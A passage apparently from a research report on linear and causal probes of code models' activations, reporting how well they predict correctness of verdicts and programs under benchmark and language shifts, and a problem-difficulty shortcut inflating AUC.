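| Verdict is right | Probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| Verdict is right | Causal probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

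Confidence hardly changed, partly because there is almost nothing in it to fit. The probes started higher than confidence but lost much of their lead. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the causal probe held up best, beating the best non-causal signal by about 0.04 on average, but it had no such advantage for gpt-oss. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six directions controlled the verdict, producing the intended one more than 90% of the time, but those directions predicted whether the verdict was right no better than random directions did.

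A change of benchmark weakened the verdict signals more. All the trained signals fell slightly below 0.5 when the study fitted them on Qwen3-Coder's solutions to contest problems and applied them to tasks that require library calls.

The signals also use a shortcut, which is the difficulty of the problem. For example, nine of ten programs might be correct for an easy problem and one of ten for a hard problem. A signal based only on difficulty gives all the programs for the easy problem the same high score and all the programs for the hard problem the same low score. Its AUC over all 20 programs is 0.90, although it doesn't separate correct programs from incorrect ones within either problem.

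After a change of language, the AUC for predicting whether a program was correct was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder in the original language, a probe given only the problem, before the model wrote any code, did about as well (0.891) as one given the finished program (0.886). A team could use these signals to decide which problems need the most thorough testing, but they are a poor way to choose the best of ten programs for the same problem.
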